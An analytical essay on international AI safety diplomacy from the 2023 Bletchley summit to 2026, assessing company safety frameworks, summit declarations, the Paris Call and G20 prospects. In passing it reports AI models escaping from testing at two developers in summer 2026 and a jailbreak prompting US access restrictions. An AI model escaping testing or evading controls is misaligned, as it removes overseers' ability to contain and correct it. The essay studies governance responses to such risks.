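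Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI replied that it was working on a framework, which it published that December. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration on the risks of frontier AI, as did the EU. Four developers also agreed there to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three still hadn't given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

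Google published its framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the second summit opened in Seoul.

### What sixteen companies promised

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 from the UAE and Zhipu from China. The commitments (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) gave the companies until the next summit, in France, to publish a framework focused on severe risks. Each had to set thresholds above which a risk would be "intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

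Each company sets its own thresholds, so it controls the most important decision. It is supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI is the United States. Britain and South Korea brought the companies together, but the pledge gave neither a special say over an American developer's thresholds.

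### Who published a framework

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul, and the other two were Nvidia and the start-up Magic.

| First framework | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024, before the summit | Google |
| June 2024 | Naver |
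| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) |
| None in METR's count | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The count would be a little higher if it included general statements on AI governance, and lower if it left out xAI, whose draft covered only future models. xAI promised a final version within three months but took six months to produce it.

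Thirteen of the signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of them had at least a draft by the deadline. Six of those seven published in the same month, around the date of the French summit. It is unlikely that all six would have done so without the deadline, so it very probably determined the timing, and some of them may have written a framework only because of it. This is level 3 influence, and it required very little of the hosts. The case is weaker for Naver, because its home government is South Korea's.

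But the three companies with the most advanced models already had frameworks. The hosts can claim some credit for when OpenAI and Google introduced theirs, though not for the idea. They mostly spread an existing practice to companies with less advanced models.

Writing a framework also takes little effort. Following it takes more once a model reaches a threshold. This happened in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons and released it with stricter security and filters. Anthropic had adopted its own rule requiring these measures before the Seoul summit, so this isn't an example of level 4 influence by Britain or South Korea. No company is known to have held back a model because of what it signed in Seoul.

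### From pledge to law

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the matter went no further.

Companies have also loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if one company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. The argument has some merit, but a developer can nearly always make it, and the Seoul promise was supposed to apply even when holding back hurt the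 company.

By then the idea was in the EU's Code of Practice and in laws in California and New York. The Code also covered Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline. California's law penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes its reasons, so the company still decides which dangers are too great. The Seoul commitments may have made such laws easier to pass, because most large developers already had the frameworks that legislators were asking for.

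### Paris and New Delhi

Governments also made a promise at Seoul, but they did worse at keeping it than the companies did with theirs. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including the United States but not China, set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Shared thresholds would have removed the weakest part of the companies' pledge, which was their freedom to choose their own thresholds.

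The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no voluntary safety commitments. France was more interested in investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in the country. Companies had met a deadline to produce safety frameworks by the summit, but RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how participants who wanted to present them had to do so in hotels around the city.

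Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain refused (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025)). The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal with national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). France got its wording into a declaration (level 2), but that wording included nothing for frontier developers to do.

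India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and won back the countries that had stayed out of the previous declaration. Almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the new one, including the United States, China and Britain. It is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Several frontier developers also promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Better testing could strengthen safeguards in languages other than English. Still, the developers were already collecting usage data, and better performance in Hindi helps them sell to India. The declaration is level 2 for India, and the promises could become level 3 if they lead the companies to do something they would not have done otherwise.

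### Singapore's list of research problems

Singapore pursued a less ambitious goal than Paris had, and made more progress with the United States and China. In April 2025 it brought together about a hundred researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and scientists from leading Chinese institutions. The Singapore Consensus, published in May, groups their priorities for AI safety research into three areas: measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems once they are in use.

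The researchers also looked for problems that competitors would gain from working on together. An airline wants its rivals' planes to be safe because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI developers have a similar interest in agreed tests for dangerous abilities, and a company can share such a test without revealing how it trains its models.

This is probably the best a small host can do without any power over developers. But the participants signed as researchers and made no promises for their employers or governments. Singapore reached level 2, if a research agenda counts as a declaration. Evidence of level 3 would be a developer moving money or people to a problem because it was on the list, and no developer is known to have done that.

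### Calls for control in 2026

The escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 brought frontier risks back into diplomacy. In her annual address on September 16, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Pacing is compatible with the Commission's aim of having Europe adopt AI as fast as possible, because a hospital, for example, can spend years learning to use existing models while developers slow down on new ones.

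Five days later, leaders of 20 countries and von der Leyen endorsed a joint text led by Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the UAE among the first supporters. The leaders ask for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents, but not for a slower pace of development. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when models cross a capability threshold.

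France then convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on September 23, where the developers sounded as worried as the governments. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming technology cliques and promoted open-source models.

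A chief executive who asks for regulation at the UN takes little risk while the US government is certain to refuse it. The request may still be sincere, since a company can want rules that also bind its competitors, but neither speech counts as changed conduct. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar complaint about the politicians in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), welcoming the calls for pacing but asking for practical solutions. Von der Leyen's call was level 1, while Finland and Norway reached level 2.

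### The Paris Call

Macron tried next, with a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). The next day's version, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

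The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut down a model within their control, even during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is new and useful, because the EU's AI Act largely exempts models at those stages. Companies and governments also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents and to publish test results in a common format.

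The Paris Call is weaker on outside testing than the Finnish and Norwegian text from September, which had called for it to be mandatory. Under the Paris Call, developers support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with a tester can therefore carry on as before, and one that doesn't can decide that a test isn't appropriate. Five of the six original signatory countries had endorsed the stronger text, which suggests that they softened their demand to get the companies' signatures.

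The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. It has no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*) and, unlike the Seoul pledge, sets no deadline. The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness because Seoul's deadline made its results visible. The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, so the promise of a shutdown mechanism doesn't cover Google's Gemini, one of the three leading families of models.

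| Text | US signed | China signed | What developers promised | Deadline or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Testing before release, in a separate agreement | Neither |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | A published safety framework | Deadline only |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Yes | Nothing on frontier risks | Neither |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Usage data, tests in more languages | Neither |
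| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing | Neither |

The Paris Call has reached level 2 so far. It would reach level 3 if, for example, Anthropic started publishing its test results in a format agreed with the signatory governments. A month is too short to expect that.

Google did sign the British-backed Dumfries House Principles in early December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the ten principles for "human-centred" AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises conferences, drafted them, so they are level 2 at most for Britain.

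### A year to agree at the United Nations

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN had already set up a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both can inform governments but have no power to give orders. In February, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

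Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and Kratsios had rejected new global structures two months earlier. The call is level 1. The UN's main advantage is its membership, since countries such as Kenya and Peru can take part without an invitation from France or the UK.

### Military AI

Military AI has its own summits, and their record is not encouraging. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series, called REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain"), in The Hague in 2023.

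| Meeting | Countries endorsing | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

Great-power support shrank at every step. One explanation is that the texts became more specific. In The Hague, countries agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly. The Seoul text added that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the text from A Coruña, in Spain, gave more detail on how armies should test AI and train the people who use it. The change of government in Washington would explain the American refusal in 2026 equally well. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries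 move ahead.

In November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, Presidents Biden and Xi separately agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had been asking for this since before the Seoul meeting, so the Dutch and Koreans probably deserve little credit for it. The Dutch and Koreans reached level 2, and no army is known to have changed a weapon or a procedure because of a REAIM text.

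The civilian summits show a similar trade-off. Both great powers backed the New Delhi text, which required almost nothing of them, but neither backed the more demanding Paris Call.

### Whether coordination needs a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, concludes that summits can't break that deadlock. It argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only when inaction does too much harm. Its hypothetical examples are AI failures that freeze financial markets and the discovery that a model is not under human control. Until then, the paper argues, the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry. It advises governments to prepare draft treaties, technical networks and private diplomatic channels, because governments in a crisis tend to use what already exists.

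The financial crisis of 2007–08, one of their cases, fits this well. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, met in London and expanded a smaller forum dating from 1999 into the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks in global finance. AI differs because the United States and China each hope to win the competition, whereas every G20 government wanted the banks to survive.

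A crisis can also push governments apart. In June 2026 the US government, worried about a jailbreak, cut foreigners off from two models. The escapes that followed in the summer were a small test of the argument. They led to several declarations within four months but didn't change the American position. Supporters can say that these incidents were too minor, but waiting for a larger one is dangerous if the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

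Chatham House later proposed that Britain act sooner. In October, it urged Britain to help other middle powers work together. In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need both the United States and China. Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper, and the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a text that fails in 2027 could be the draft that governments return to after an accident.

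British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 year and seek a single set of global safety standards. After the Paris meeting in November, the British government repeated that it wanted to take international standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block a text. A British proposal for a new institution would probably fail for that reason. A narrower proposal on how to test for loss of control has a better chance, because British and American testers already evaluate models together and China has its own reasons to want models that obey their operators. Britain could also give developers a publication deadline, which was the most effective part of the Seoul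 pledge.
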